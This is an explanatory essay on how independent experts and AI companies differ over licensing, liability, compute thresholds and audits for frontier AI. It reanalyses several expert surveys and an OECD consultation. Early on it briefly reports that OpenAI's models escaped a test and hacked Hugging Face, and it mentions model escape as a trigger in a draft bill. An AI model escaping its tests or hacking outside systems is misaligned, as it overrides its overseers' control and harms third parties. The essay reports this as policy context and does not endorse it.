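# How Independent Experts Disagree About AI Licensing, Liability, Compute Thresholds and Audits, and What That Shows About Company Objections

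## The four instruments and the question about company objections

Licensing, liability, compute thresholds and mandatory audits are four legal instruments that lawmakers and scholars have proposed for governing the most capable AI systems. They would apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train those systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AI safety researchers and governance scholars outside these companies disagree about which instruments to use and how to design them. Their disagreement matters both for drafting laws and for interpreting a company's objection to a safety bill.

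The question comes up because some developers warn of catastrophe but also oppose particular rules meant to prevent one. OpenAI opposed SB 53, California's safety law for frontier developers. In August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). By then OpenAI's models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month developers also split over a Massachusetts proposal that would require them to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic disagreed with other large firms about it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Split as Massachusetts Pushes Nation's Toughest AI Safety Rules* (2026) also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI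 disagreed. Weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

A company may oppose a safety bill because it thinks the bill is badly designed. The objection is sincere if the company would still object when the bill cost it nothing. It is strategic if the company objects because the bill is expensive, whatever it believes about the merits. In cases of motivated belief, executives really hold the view, but their interests helped form it. Outsiders have trouble telling these apart because a company would give much the same public reasons in each case.

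Anthropic's draft federal bill, for example, gave the government only a narrow power to halt a dangerous model. The draft leaked in October 2026 and put the company on the defensive (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*). In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accused the company of putting its business interests ahead of safety. The draft's text fits that reading, but it also fits a more charitable one from Charlie Bullock, a legal scholar Mowshowitz quoted. Bullock suggested that a person who takes safety seriously might still trim emergency powers if they did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly.

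The companies' record does not settle the matter either. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders accused Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of taking no meaningful steps to back up earlier promises to stop development if their safeguards fell short. Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that in late November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent voluntary pauses while calling for tighter rules. Support for regulation can be self-interested too. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that some proposals could favour powerful incumbents and reduce competition.

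Independent experts provide a comparison for company objections because they would not have to pay for the rule. To make that comparison, we first need to know exactly what the experts agree or disagree with.

### What each instrument does

Licensing requires a developer to get government permission before it trains or releases a covered model. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, contains such a rule. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need government authorization to develop or distribute advanced models, and each model would need approval before deployment. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, called the result a permitting process in all but name. This is easy to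 miss in the sponsors' own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which promises rules and "model review processes" but never uses the word permit. The bill's best-known provision, the prohibition on superintelligence, is a ban rather than a licensing rule, because no permit could lift it. Guha and colleagues discuss licensing both models and actors, which is roughly the difference between approving a drug and chartering a bank.

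A licence requires a developer to get permission before proceeding, while a power to block lets the developer proceed until somebody stops it. Anthropic's draft bill would create a power to block. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Department of Commerce could halt a model only by going to a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An expert could easily support that power and oppose a licence.

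Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it happens, which victims enforce by suing for damages. If an attacker uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital might sue the developer. Under strict liability, it would have to prove that the model caused its loss. Under negligence, it would also have to prove that the developer was careless, perhaps by skipping a test that a reasonable company would have run. In the United States, much of this law is state common law, which judges build up case by case, so the hospital could attempt the suit without a new AI statute. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the company's draft bill would preserve state common law, in a statement that thezvi reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Legislators can also write the standard of care themselves.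 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want AI firms to have a duty of care, which a plaintiff must show was breached to prove negligence.

Licensing regulates AI before harm occurs (lawyers call this *ex ante*), while liability applies afterward (*ex post*), through the courts. Developers may still respond to liability long before a court acts. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm, its developer's expected cost under strict liability is $10 million. If $4 million of extra testing would cut the chance to 0.5%, it would save $5 million in expected payments, so a purely self-interested developer would pay for it. This reasoning fails if the developer could never pay $1 billion, or if victims could not trace the harm to the model. A licensing authority avoids both problems by refusing a permit until the developer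 runs the tests, but it has to know which tests matter.

A compute threshold only determines who has to obey a rule. It usually counts the floating-point operations (FLOPs), or arithmetic steps, used to train a model. The House version of the Sanders–Casar bill sets the threshold at 10^25 operations and lets the head of the new department adjust it every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. California's SB 53 sets it at 10^26, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the House bill but not the California law. Crossing the threshold would bring a pause and then a licence under the House bill, while in California it brings mainly duties to publish and report. Drafters can also add financial criteria. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's policy framework covers companies that train very large models and have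 either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Someone who thinks compute is a poor measure of danger may therefore still want strict duties for the largest developers.

An audit mandate requires a developer to let an outside body check its models or safety practices. Illinois enacted the first such state mandate for frontier developers in July 2026, with yearly audits starting in 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). These audits compare a company's conduct with a standard, which in Illinois the developer sets. Auditors confirm that the company follows its own published safety framework, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore pass by following it. Lawyers' descriptions of the duty vary. Crowell & Moring's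 *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* refers to audits "examining model risks and mitigations", which sounds more thorough.

In an October 2026 letter to California, summarised in the Russian-language report *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), OpenAI proposed two separate kinds of review. A yearly audit would check whether a developer keeps its published rules and legal obligations. Technical evaluators would examine the evidence that a model is safe whenever serious risks appeared during training, testing or internal use. People call both of these audits, but only the technical evaluation could find that a model is dangerous even though its developer broke no rule.

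Since the instruments do different jobs, one law can use several. A legislature could require a permit above 10^26 FLOP, order yearly audits of compliance with it, and leave victims free to sue. Proposals already combine the instruments. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would scale audits to a developer's revenue and resources and let the commerce secretary suspend development in the face of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. It would also license organisations to carry out the assessments, which is a licence for auditors rather than for models. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for both liability rules and government authority to halt catastrophically risky models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

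The views of an expert or a company are therefore better described by design point than as "for or against regulation." A design point is one specific choice within a rule, such as who pays the auditor or where the threshold is set.

### Where people disagree

Two people can reject the same licensing bill for unrelated reasons, and it helps to ask how far up the argument they part ways.

They may disagree about the size of the risk. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a hoax. In a less dramatic dispute over risk, Guha and colleagues doubted that language models added much to the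 danger of biological weapons, because Wikipedia gave a would-be attacker similar pointers. They were judging older systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

People who agree about the risk may still disagree about whether to regulate yet. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Guha and colleagues lean towards caution about heavy regulation and argue that reforms outside AI law would address some of the harms better.

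Experts also disagree about the choice of instrument. Ketan Ramakrishnan, another legal scholar, called Anthropic's draft bill "astonishingly bad", while Bullock thought it "pretty reasonable". Bullock also wanted new bills to go further than the Frontier Act, so his milder verdict did not come from doubts about the danger or about legislation.

Maas (2023), in *Advanced AI governance*, sorted the research literature in a related way, into work that clarifies the problem, identifies options or prescribes policy. He found more organised work on the problem than on concrete proposals, so views on which instrument to choose probably rest on less research than views on the problem.

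A scholar who rejects licensing because she thinks the danger is exaggerated lends little support to a company that calls the danger catastrophic and also rejects licensing. The relevant comparison is with experts who share the company's stated view of the risk and still oppose the rule.

### Who counts as independent, and what their views can show

An independent expert is a researcher or scholar with no job, shares or paid role at an AI company. This definition excludes some well-informed people, such as Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems who publicly backed the Sanders–Casar bill. His support is informative, arguably more so because it runs against his employer's likely commercial interest.

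The definition is also stricter than some legal tests. Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, but the developer still hires the auditor. A researcher who took that work would have a paid role, and so would satisfy the statute but not the definition. Anthropic has suggested to California that a common fund managed by the state should pay evaluators, so developers would not pay them directly. Independence can also mean control over the writing. Bengio and colleagues call their writing team independent because it had full discretion over the content of their report, and they list Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the companies that reviewed it.

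Evidence about what such experts think includes surveys, expert panels and joint reports. A survey can show how common a view is among the people who answered, but its wording can be ambiguous. Respondents who endorse "third-party audits" may have in mind a compliance check, a technical evaluation or both. An expert panel, in which members discuss a question or revise their answers after seeing those of others, can show which views members still hold afterwards, but it may hide the minority views that matter most here. Some joint reports don't take a position on which instrument to use. The report by Bengio and colleagues makes no policy recommendations, so it is evidence about the risk but offers little evidence of whether its writers favour licensing.

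Unlike surveys, published arguments give the reasons for a view and what would change the author's mind, but they cannot show how many others agree. A field study can show whether an instrument works in practice, for instance whether auditors get the access they need, though it cannot show how much delay a given gain in safety is worth.

Experts who take positions on actual bills come closest to a company's situation, because they have to judge a full text. But people back or oppose a bill as a package, and partly for tactical reasons. Bullock criticized the Anthropic draft partly because he thought politics had moved towards safety since July. Unless experts say which clause they object to, their position on a bill is weak evidence of what they think about any one design point.

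If many independent experts object to a design point, a company that objects to the same point is more plausibly sincere, but if almost none do, self-interest becomes the more likely explanation. The calculation behind this inference takes more care.

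## Surveys that found agreement on safety practices

Experts largely agree on what a careful AI developer should do. In April and May 2023, a team at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, invited 92 specialists to take a survey, and 51 replied. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports that, on average across 50 practices, 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that labs should follow the practice and 4.6% disagreed. How much we can learn from these figures about a company's objection depends on what the respondents were agreeing to.

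### What experts thought labs should do

Each statement described something that "AGI labs" should do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The labs included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Respondents answered on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the average across all statements was 1.39. They could skip 20 of the 50 statements, so some results are based on answers from fewer than 40 people.

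Of the 51 respondents, 50 (98%) agreed that labs should "commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models", 43 of them strongly and seven somewhat. The other somewhat disagreed. The same share supported testing models for dangerous capabilities and assessing risks before release. Audits of a lab's governance structures, meaning how the company makes decisions rather than what its model can do, scored lower (1.34 against 1.80 for third-party model audits). Schuett and colleagues guessed that fewer people knew about them. Someone who wants outsiders to test a model may not think much of a compliance audit like the one in Illinois, so the 98% may not indicate support for a statute that requires one.

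Respondents were less supportive of giving other people advance notice. The lowest-scoring practice was notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model (0.44), the only one of the 50 that fewer than half of respondents supported. The next lowest were not deploying models much more capable than any existing ones (0.64), letting researchers from other labs scrutinise a model before release (0.72), notifying parties whom the model will harm (0.89) and notifying an appropriate state actor before deployment (0.90). Registering training runs "above a certain size" with a state actor, the practice on the list closest to a compute threshold, scored slightly higher, at 1.06.

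Even these scores are positive. Five respondents disagreed with notifying a state actor and five with registering training runs, about one in ten in each case. The team deliberately did not specify which state actor it meant, and speculated that this uncertainty had lowered the score for registration. General distrust of government is a less likely explanation, since respondents gave a score of 1.72 to reporting accidents and near misses to state actors and other labs.

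Lab staff appeared to agree most strongly with the practices. Their mean agreement was 1.54, compared with 1.36 for people in civil society (think tanks and nonprofits) and 1.16 for academics. Schuett and colleagues found that lab staff's overall agreement was significantly higher, statistically, than that of each other group, but they found no significant difference on any single statement. They suggested that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more.

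That ranking is weak evidence. The overall test pooled every rating, although each person gave at least 30, so a few people who habitually chose "strongly agree" could make a difference between groups look more certain than it was. The reported averages are also hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which lists each group's mean for every statement. A simple average of those means is about 1.42 for lab staff and 1.39 for everyone else, with academics slightly higher than lab staff at about 1.45.

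The individual statements are more relevant to company objections, though no more conclusive. Lab staff gave 0.55 to notifying a state actor before deployment, while everyone else gave it 1.23. The scores were 0.87 and 1.32 for registering large training runs, and 1.36 and 1.91 for pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities. These gaps are weak evidence that lab staff support safety practices less when outsiders can interfere, because the appendix compares only 25 lab staff with 22 others, and a few gaps this large would turn up by chance among 50 statements. Some gaps also point the other way. Lab staff gave 1.22 to letting rival labs' researchers examine their models, while everyone else gave it 0.25.

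These respondents answered anonymously and were not speaking for their employers. The survey team had picked them for their experience in safety and governance. Of the 33 who agreed to be listed by name, 11 gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one gave Anthropic and none gave OpenAI. Their private answers can differ a good deal from what their companies' lobbyists tell legislatures.

About half the respondents worked at labs, so not all of them were independent experts. This makes no difference for audits, which respondents outside the labs rated 1.82 and lab staff rated 1.80.

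### Whether experts thought the practices would work

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) asked experts how much safety measures would help, which is a different question from whether labs should adopt them. Its 76 respondents had expertise in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination and bias, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. About 41% worked in academia, 40% in the nonprofit sector and 8% in industry, so this group comes much closer to the definition of independent experts. The two surveys are not wholly separate, since Noemi Dreksler of the Centre for the Governance of AI worked on both.

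Respondents considered 27 measures that developers of general-purpose AI could take, several of which were also in the 2023 list. They said how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks that the European Union's AI Act covers. The table shows the share who somewhat or strongly agreed for two of the measures.

| Risk | Third-party audits before deployment | Registering large training runs in advance |
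|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 87% | 46% |
| Disruption of critical sectors | 79% | 42% |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | 79% | 34% |
| Negative effects on democratic processes | 62% | 32% |

Audits were among the most highly rated measures. Registration ranked last of the 27 measures for CBRN risks and no higher than fourth from last for any other risk, though in 2023, 78% of respondents had agreed that labs should register their large training runs. The samples differ, so the drop might partly reflect who answered, but the change of question probably explains much of it. Registration lets a government know that a large run is coming, but what follows is up to the government, so a respondent could easily think that labs should register without expecting this to prevent an attack. When rating registration against CBRN risks, 22% gave a neutral answer,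 so the low scores do not mean that most experts thought it useless.

These percentages pool all 76 respondents, so specialists in discrimination helped to rate measures against nuclear and biological risks, although respondents could answer "I don't know". Opinion about audits differed by 25 percentage points between CBRN risks and risks to democratic processes, which suggests that "do experts think audits work?" is too broad a question. An auditor can test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, but is less likely to predict what a million users will do with it during an election.

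Uuk and colleagues also reported that at least 91% of respondents thought each measure was technically feasible, with 98% for audits. These figures are weaker evidence than they look because respondents did not rate feasibility separately. "Not feasible" was an option alongside the agreement ratings and "I don't know", so the figures seem to include everyone who chose another option, even those who answered "I don't know". Technical feasibility also does not cover whether there are enough qualified auditors or who would pay them.

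Each expert also chose a preferred combination of up to ten measures. These choices are more useful because the limit forced experts to leave out most of the list. Third-party audits, pre-deployment risk assessments, and the reporting of safety incidents and security information each appeared in more than 40% of the combinations. Between 51% and 78% of respondents, depending on the risk, thought it would be effective for a third party to set risk or capability limits that trigger an immediate halt. This measure is the closest to a government's power to block a model, although the third party need not be a government.

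### Why a practice is easier to endorse than a law

Many of the 2023 statements are hard to reject as written. One was that labs should establish "appropriate" safety restrictions, and another was that they should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Disagreeing with the first would almost amount to favouring inappropriate restrictions, and two respondents with incompatible ideas of what is appropriate could both tick "strongly agree".

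Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording had raised agreement, and called the result "a feature, not a bug" because others could then make the popular practices concrete. They did not ask respondents for their reasons or say when labs should start following the practices, so one respondent might have meant immediately and another once AGI was near.

Respondents could endorse all 50 practices without considering their combined cost, or which to drop if a lab could afford only 20. The sample may also have increased agreement, since people who study AI safety for a living are likely to approve of safety practices. The team conceded that it had probably favoured experts it already knew, and that people who chose to answer might differ from those who did not.

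Respondents distinguished between practices, and a quarter of them said they did not know whether labs should adopt an enterprise risk management framework (a company-wide system for handling risk). So their agreement on outside testing probably reflects a real belief that developers should not be the only ones to check their own models, but it doesn't show what laws they wanted.

A legislator who turned the audit statement into a bill would still have to decide which models are powerful enough to count, who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may inspect, and whether a bad report stops the release. The 50 people who endorsed audits might disagree on every one of these, and experts who write about audits do dispute their design. Experts were also divided on thresholds in a survey that asked about them specifically. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues acknowledged in *New Survey*,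 a summary for the centre's website, that future work would have to settle the details of the practices.

Schuett and colleagues set out a simple model of how such details get settled: companies experiment, best practices emerge, those practices inform technical standards, and the standards become law. They mainly hoped to help best practices emerge, though they thought their results could also inform standards and law. An expert might agree with them about best practices and still oppose writing those practices into law. Companies can revise a voluntary practice in weeks if it proves useless, whereas a legislature may take years to amend a statute. The expert might also distrust the agency that would enforce the rule, or expect large companies to handle the paperwork while small ones give up.

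Uuk and colleagues seem to avoid part of this problem, because they asked respondents to assume that each measure was legally required. But respondents also had to assume that developers would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. Opponents and supporters of a mandate often disagree on these points. Someone who thought that audits would work under a competent regulator, but that no such regulator existed, should have scored audits highly and could still consistently oppose an audit bill. The team listed this assumption among the study's limitations.

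They nevertheless concluded that effective regulation should mandate independent oversight and robust reporting. That may well be right, but the ratings alone are not enough to establish it. The conclusion also depends on real regulators being good enough and the reduction in risk being worth the cost, and respondents were not asked to judge either.

Experts can also support a law requiring a practice that they don't think labs should adopt on their own. At a workshop that accompanied the 2023 survey, the 21 attendees discussed obstacles to best practices. One obstacle was that labs might give up profit for safety only if their competitors did the same. A person who believes this might oppose a single lab holding back its best model, since a less careful rival would overtake it, but support a law that held back every lab. On the survey, she would count as an opponent of the practice. So mean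 agreement with "labs should" statements may understate support for some mandates and overstate it for others.

Workshop participants also worried that if labs identified and disclosed risks, plaintiffs could use the information against the labs in court. An expert who wants labs to publish their risk assessments might therefore hesitate to support a strict liability rule, or want protection for companies that disclose. Neither survey's list of practices included a liability rule or a licence, so high average agreement with those practices cannot show that experts favour either.

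How much a company rejects therefore matters a lot in judging its objection. A developer could accept the 2023 statement on audits and still object to hiring outside evaluators every four months, as the Massachusetts proposal would require. The 98% agreement is no reason to doubt that developer's sincerity, because respondents said nothing about the interval. A developer that refused any outside testing before release would be in a much weaker position, because only one of 51 respondents disagreed with such testing, and only somewhat.

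## The survey that found a split on compute thresholds

The 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues did not ask how large a training run must be before a lab should register it, or whether size was worth measuring at all. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put questions of that kind to a larger group, and the answers were much more mixed. It reported how far experts agreed with 98 statements about thresholds, meaning points fixed in advance above which extra precautions become necessary.

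The team came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose members are mostly rich countries. From mid-September to mid-October 2024 they invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these, 166 took part and 116 finished. Every question was optional, so the number of people rating each statement fell from about 160 at the start to about 113 at the end. The scale again ran from -2 to 2.

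Compute thresholds were one of four main types of threshold in the questionnaire. The others were capability thresholds, which specify what a model can do and which safeguards would then be adequate; risk thresholds, which specify how likely and how severe a harm may be; and red lines, which are capabilities that no safeguard would make acceptable. Unlike in 2023, respondents could not approve of everything, because some statements excluded each other, such as one calling for a single compute threshold and another calling for at least two tiers.

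### What respondents agreed on

Most respondents did not want AI companies to set thresholds by themselves. That option had the lowest mean agreement of the 98 statements, at -1.43. Letting companies set thresholds for now and governments later scored -1.03, and letting governments alone set them scored -0.42. Respondents preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). On average, they were neutral about letting companies choose their own thresholds within outer limits set by governments (-0.03).

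The most popular statement was that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold (1.56). Respondents also thought that conflicts of interest could influence how thresholds are set (1.54), and that companies might downplay risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold (1.44). About a fifth of the sample worked in the private sector. If they had, on average, disagreed with outside verification, everyone else would have had to average almost exactly 2 to produce a mean of 1.56, so private-sector respondents must have mostly accepted it too.

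Support for enforcement by government authorities was nearly as high (1.46). This is weaker evidence of support for legislation because, as the team conceded, some respondents may have read "enforceable" as a property of a threshold rather than a call for a legal power.

### Where the answers spread out

Schuett and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. Respondents disagreed most about whether some thresholds should be defined in terms of training compute (0.97). The next highest standard deviations were for using capability thresholds to decide whether to pause development (0.958) and having separate thresholds for open models, whose weights anyone can download (0.945). Respondents also differed over giving companies the main responsibility for finding adequate safeguards (0.919) and over letting third-party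 auditors verify thresholds whether or not the auditors are accredited (0.903).

These figures show a spread of opinion more than two opposing camps. The standard deviation would have been 2 if half the respondents had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, and 1 if half had somewhat agreed and half had somewhat disagreed.

Two of the disputes look smaller when the statements specify conditions. Using capability thresholds to decide on a pause scored 0.50. Pausing when a company has exceeded such a threshold and cannot put adequate safeguards in place scored 0.83, and pausing after a system crosses a red line scored 1.27. Similarly, "unaccredited or accredited" auditors scored 0.46, while accredited third parties scored 1.28. Respondents wanted outside auditors, but many apparently wanted them vetted first. A fair number of experts would therefore side with a company that objected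 to unaccredited auditors, but far fewer would if it objected to accredited ones.

Opinion about compute also depended on what the threshold was for.

| Statement about training compute thresholds | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| They should not be used on their own to decide that a system poses unacceptable risk | 1.20 |
| Companies that exceed one should do additional risk assessments | 0.97 |
| Companies that exceed one should notify an independent public body | 0.79 |
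| They should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Companies that exceed one should notify the government | 0.65 |
| Some thresholds should be defined in terms of training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be at least two tiers | 0.24 |
| There should be a single one | -0.53 |

The team read 0.28 as neither agreement nor disagreement. The corresponding scores for capability thresholds, risk thresholds and red lines were all above 1.

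Respondents gave 0.68 to selecting systems for scrutiny by their training compute but only 0.28 to defining any threshold by compute. This is odd, because the first requires the second. The team did not explain the difference. Some respondents may have rejected the second statement because they read "defined in terms of training compute" as a claim that compute measures danger, while still accepting compute as an easy way to decide which models to test. The statements about what companies should do all begin with "if", so someone who opposed compute thresholds could also agree with them.

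Many respondents had no firm view on the details. When asked about having at least two tiers, 13.7% answered "I don't know", the highest proportion for any statement, and 24.2% were neutral.

The team also never asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and admitted that the survey may have implied they were. Some experts doubted that thresholds were suitable. When the team presented preliminary results to an expert group in November 2024, participants said that any use of thresholds needed a well-reasoned basis, according to the OECD's meeting summary (2025). They thought a threshold might suit a risk that rises steeply past a certain point, as with speed limits for vehicles, but might not suit other risks.

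### Reasons people gave for and against compute

To protect respondents' anonymity, the survey team has not published their full written comments. The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which closed on 1 October 2024, gives a better idea of their possible reasons. Anyone could answer its six open questions, including how far compute-based thresholds were appropriate. Of the 45 participants, at least three also took the survey, and at least one apparently used a pseudonym.

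Two policy analysts sorted the comments and counted how many participants made each point. The most common argument for compute thresholds, made by 19 participants, was that compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, so regulators can use it to assess a system before its release. Twelve liked that compute can be counted, and six said a threshold could be enforced. Another participant suggested that thresholds would single out well-resourced developers and spare smaller ones.

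On the other side, 25 participants said compute was an imperfect proxy for risk. Fourteen expected any fixed threshold to go out of date, partly because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computation. Four worried about systems escaping oversight. One participant said a low threshold would catch too many models and a high one would miss some that already do harm, making the threshold "a decorative measure rather than a meaningful indicator of risk".

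Three participants thought compute thresholds were enough by themselves, four strongly opposed them, and another 26 wanted to combine them with other kinds of threshold. That fits the survey, in which respondents agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

The alternatives to compute thresholds also have problems. Survey respondents agreed that capability thresholds are hard to set because existing tests are limited (1.21), and that risk thresholds are hard to set because there are no reliable ways to estimate risk (1.23). Compute is easier to measure than capability or risk. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how much relevance to give up for a number that a regulator can check.

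Participants also recommended readings on both sides. Eight named Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which defends compute as a first filter for closer scrutiny. Seven named an essay by Hooker (2024), who called compute thresholds as currently implemented "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Lennart Heim and Sara Hooker both took part in the consultation.

The survey took place during a public dispute about compute. Around the same time, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, questioned whether regulation should depend on it, and Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* described compute thresholds as falling out of favour. A survey a year earlier or later might have found somewhat different scores.

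### The gap between the private sector and everyone else

The team compared private-sector respondents with all the others and left out any statement for which the difference could plausibly have been zero. They reported these five differences.

| Statement | Private sector | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | -0.167 | 0.788 | 0.955 |
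| Open models should have separate thresholds | -0.417 | 0.515 | 0.932 |
| Companies that exceed capability thresholds should notify an independent public body | 0.5 | 1.333 | 0.833 |
| The limits of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set | 0.667 | 1.455 | 0.788 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | -0.083 | 0.697 | 0.780 |

Private-sector respondents gave the lower score each time. Four of the statements would constrain developers or determine which systems get attention, so commercial interest is one obvious explanation. The statement about the limits of existing tests, however, proposes no rule. If people in companies trust tests of a model's capabilities more than others do, they have less need for a rough proxy like compute, which could explain their answer about compute, though that belief also suits developers' commercial interests.

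The gap probably comes from very few respondents. The demographic percentages imply that about 25 worked in the private sector, but 25 whole-number ratings cannot average -0.167, because the nearest possible values are -0.16 and -0.20. All five private-sector scores are multiples of one twelfth (-0.167 is -2/12), and all five scores for the other respondents are multiples of one thirty-third (0.788 is 26/33). That suggests groups of 12 and 33. Groups of 24 and 66 would also fit, but only if all ten rating totals were even.

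The paper doesn't report the sizes of the two groups. The same denominators fit all five statements, so the team may have compared only the people who rated every statement and never answered "I don't know". Those 45 people would not quite match the full sample, because their combined average on using compute for scrutiny would be 0.53, compared with 0.68 for everyone who answered.

The private sector's slight opposition comes from only 12 people, whose ratings would add up to -2. If two of them had each been one step more favourable, the average would have been zero. It is safer to say that the private sector was about neutral and that the others were in favour.

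The paper also misprints the confidence interval, which is the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data. It gives the interval as -0.148 to -0.43, which doesn't contain the reported gap of -0.955. The decimal point in the first number is almost certainly misplaced, because -0.955 is exactly midway between -1.48 and -0.43. With that correction, the real difference could be as small as 0.43 points or as large as 1.48.

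The compute gap also came from a search through 98 statements for the largest differences. If the intervals are the usual 95% ones, about five statements would seem to show a real gap by luck even if the sectors agreed on everything. The compute gap is around three and a half times the standard error implied by its corrected interval, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it. But the largest of many noisy differences is usually an overestimate, so the true gap is probably smaller than 0.955.

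"Private sector" also covers much more than frontier developers. Named respondents included people from Google, IBM and the consultancy PwC. Four Microsoft employees are listed on a single line, so they may have filled in one questionnaire together. The team had invited researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but no named respondent listed any of these companies as an affiliation. About two thirds of respondents stayed anonymous, and some of them may have worked there.

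The consultation's participants were similarly mixed. Two of them signed the comments from ACT | The App Association, a trade body for small technology companies. In their letter, they referred the OECD to the association's own AI principles and did not mention compute.

This makes simple self-interest a weaker explanation. A small firm that will never train a model near the threshold has a commercial reason to support compute thresholds, because they exempt it. If most of the 12 came from such firms, we would expect them to support thresholds out of self-interest. The firms might still worry that a rule aimed at larger developers would delay the models they rely on or raise their price, or that legislators would later lower the threshold.

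Some company objections also match those of people outside companies. In July 2024 the AI developer Cohere argued in *The Limits of Thresholds* that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Twenty-five consultation participants said something similar.

### Why sector matters even though outsiders disagree

Experts outside companies disagreed about compute thresholds, and private-sector respondents tended to rate them lower. Both can be true because sector may explain only a small part of the disagreement. To find the share of the variance that a two-way split explains, multiply the two groups' shares by the squared gap between their means, then divide by the total variance (the square of the standard deviation, here 0.97). The paper gives no sector gap for the most disputed statement, on defining some thresholds by compute. If it was as large as the 0.955 gap for scrutiny,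 sector would account for 0.216 × 0.784 × 0.955² / 0.97², or about 16% of the variance. The other 84% would be disagreement among people in the same group, and nearly four fifths of respondents were outside the private sector.

An average can hide these dissenters. A group of 33 would score 0.788 on using compute for scrutiny if six strongly agreed, 19 somewhat agreed, three were neutral and five somewhat disagreed. About 15% of the outsiders would then share the objection, a much larger minority than opposed third-party model audits in 2023. The actual breakdown could be quite different, because the paper reports each sector's average but not how many people in it objected. The paper therefore cannot show how common a company's objection is among independent experts.

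Researchers were still divided a year later. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a paper about the role of a leading machine-learning conference, described a "clear lack of consensus" among those who favour well-designed compute thresholds, those who would avoid them, and those who would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. Even so, using a compute threshold to trigger legal duties is now broadly established in advanced economies, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

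## Wider surveys, Delphi panels and joint reports

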